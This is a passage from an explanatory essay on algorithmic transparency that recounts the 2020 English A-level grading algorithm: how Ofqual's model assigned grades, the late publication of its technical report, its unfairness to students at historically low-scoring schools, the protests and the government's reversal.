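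Direct evidence on this question is hard to find, even from 2025 and 2026. Tomaino and colleagues' field experiment came close. Customer inquiries fell after a purpose explanation, but the fall could reflect fewer justified complaints, fewer unjustified ones or both.

### England's 2020 A-level grades

The best-known public protest against an algorithm followed the publication of an unusually detailed account of how it worked. In 2020, England cancelled its A-level exams, which largely determine university places, because of the pandemic. The exam regulator, Ofqual, asked schools to predict each student's grade and to rank their students in every subject. For most classes, an algorithm decided how many of each grade to give a school, based mainly on the school's results in the previous three years and its current students' earlier exam results. It then assigned those grades to students in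 rank order. Grades in small classes depended partly or wholly on the teachers' predictions.

Ofqual had consulted the public on its approach in April. On 13 August, the day students got their results, it published a technical report of more than 300 pages setting out the aim, the formulas and tests of accuracy. The report came close to what Loi and colleagues recommend, but students got it too late to influence the design.

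About 39% of grades were lower than the schools had predicted. A brilliant student at a school where nobody had recently earned a top grade could struggle to get one, however well she worked. By Leben's standard, this is a clear sign of unfairness because she could not have changed her school's past results. Private schools, which tend to have smaller classes, saw a larger rise in top grades than state comprehensives.

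Students had little chance to contest their grades individually, because their schools had to appeal for them, on narrow grounds such as an error in the data. On 15 August, Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams, but it withdrew them within hours. Students protested outside the Department for Education, and campaigners prepared legal challenges. On 17 August, the government and Ofqual gave way, and every student received the higher of the school's prediction and the algorithm's grade.

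Critics could use the published method, but it is impossible to say how much it contributed. Most students needed only to compare two grades to know that they had lost out, and newspapers could use the overall results to compare types of school. Hundreds of thousands of people received their grades on the same day and could protest together, whereas a lender's rejected applicants get separate letters and don't know one another.

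The reversal restored overly generous predictions along with accurate ones, so it did not single out the grades that were wrong. The share of grades at A or above rose to about 38%, from about 25% the year before. A student whose school had underrated her gained nothing, unless the algorithm had already raised her grade.
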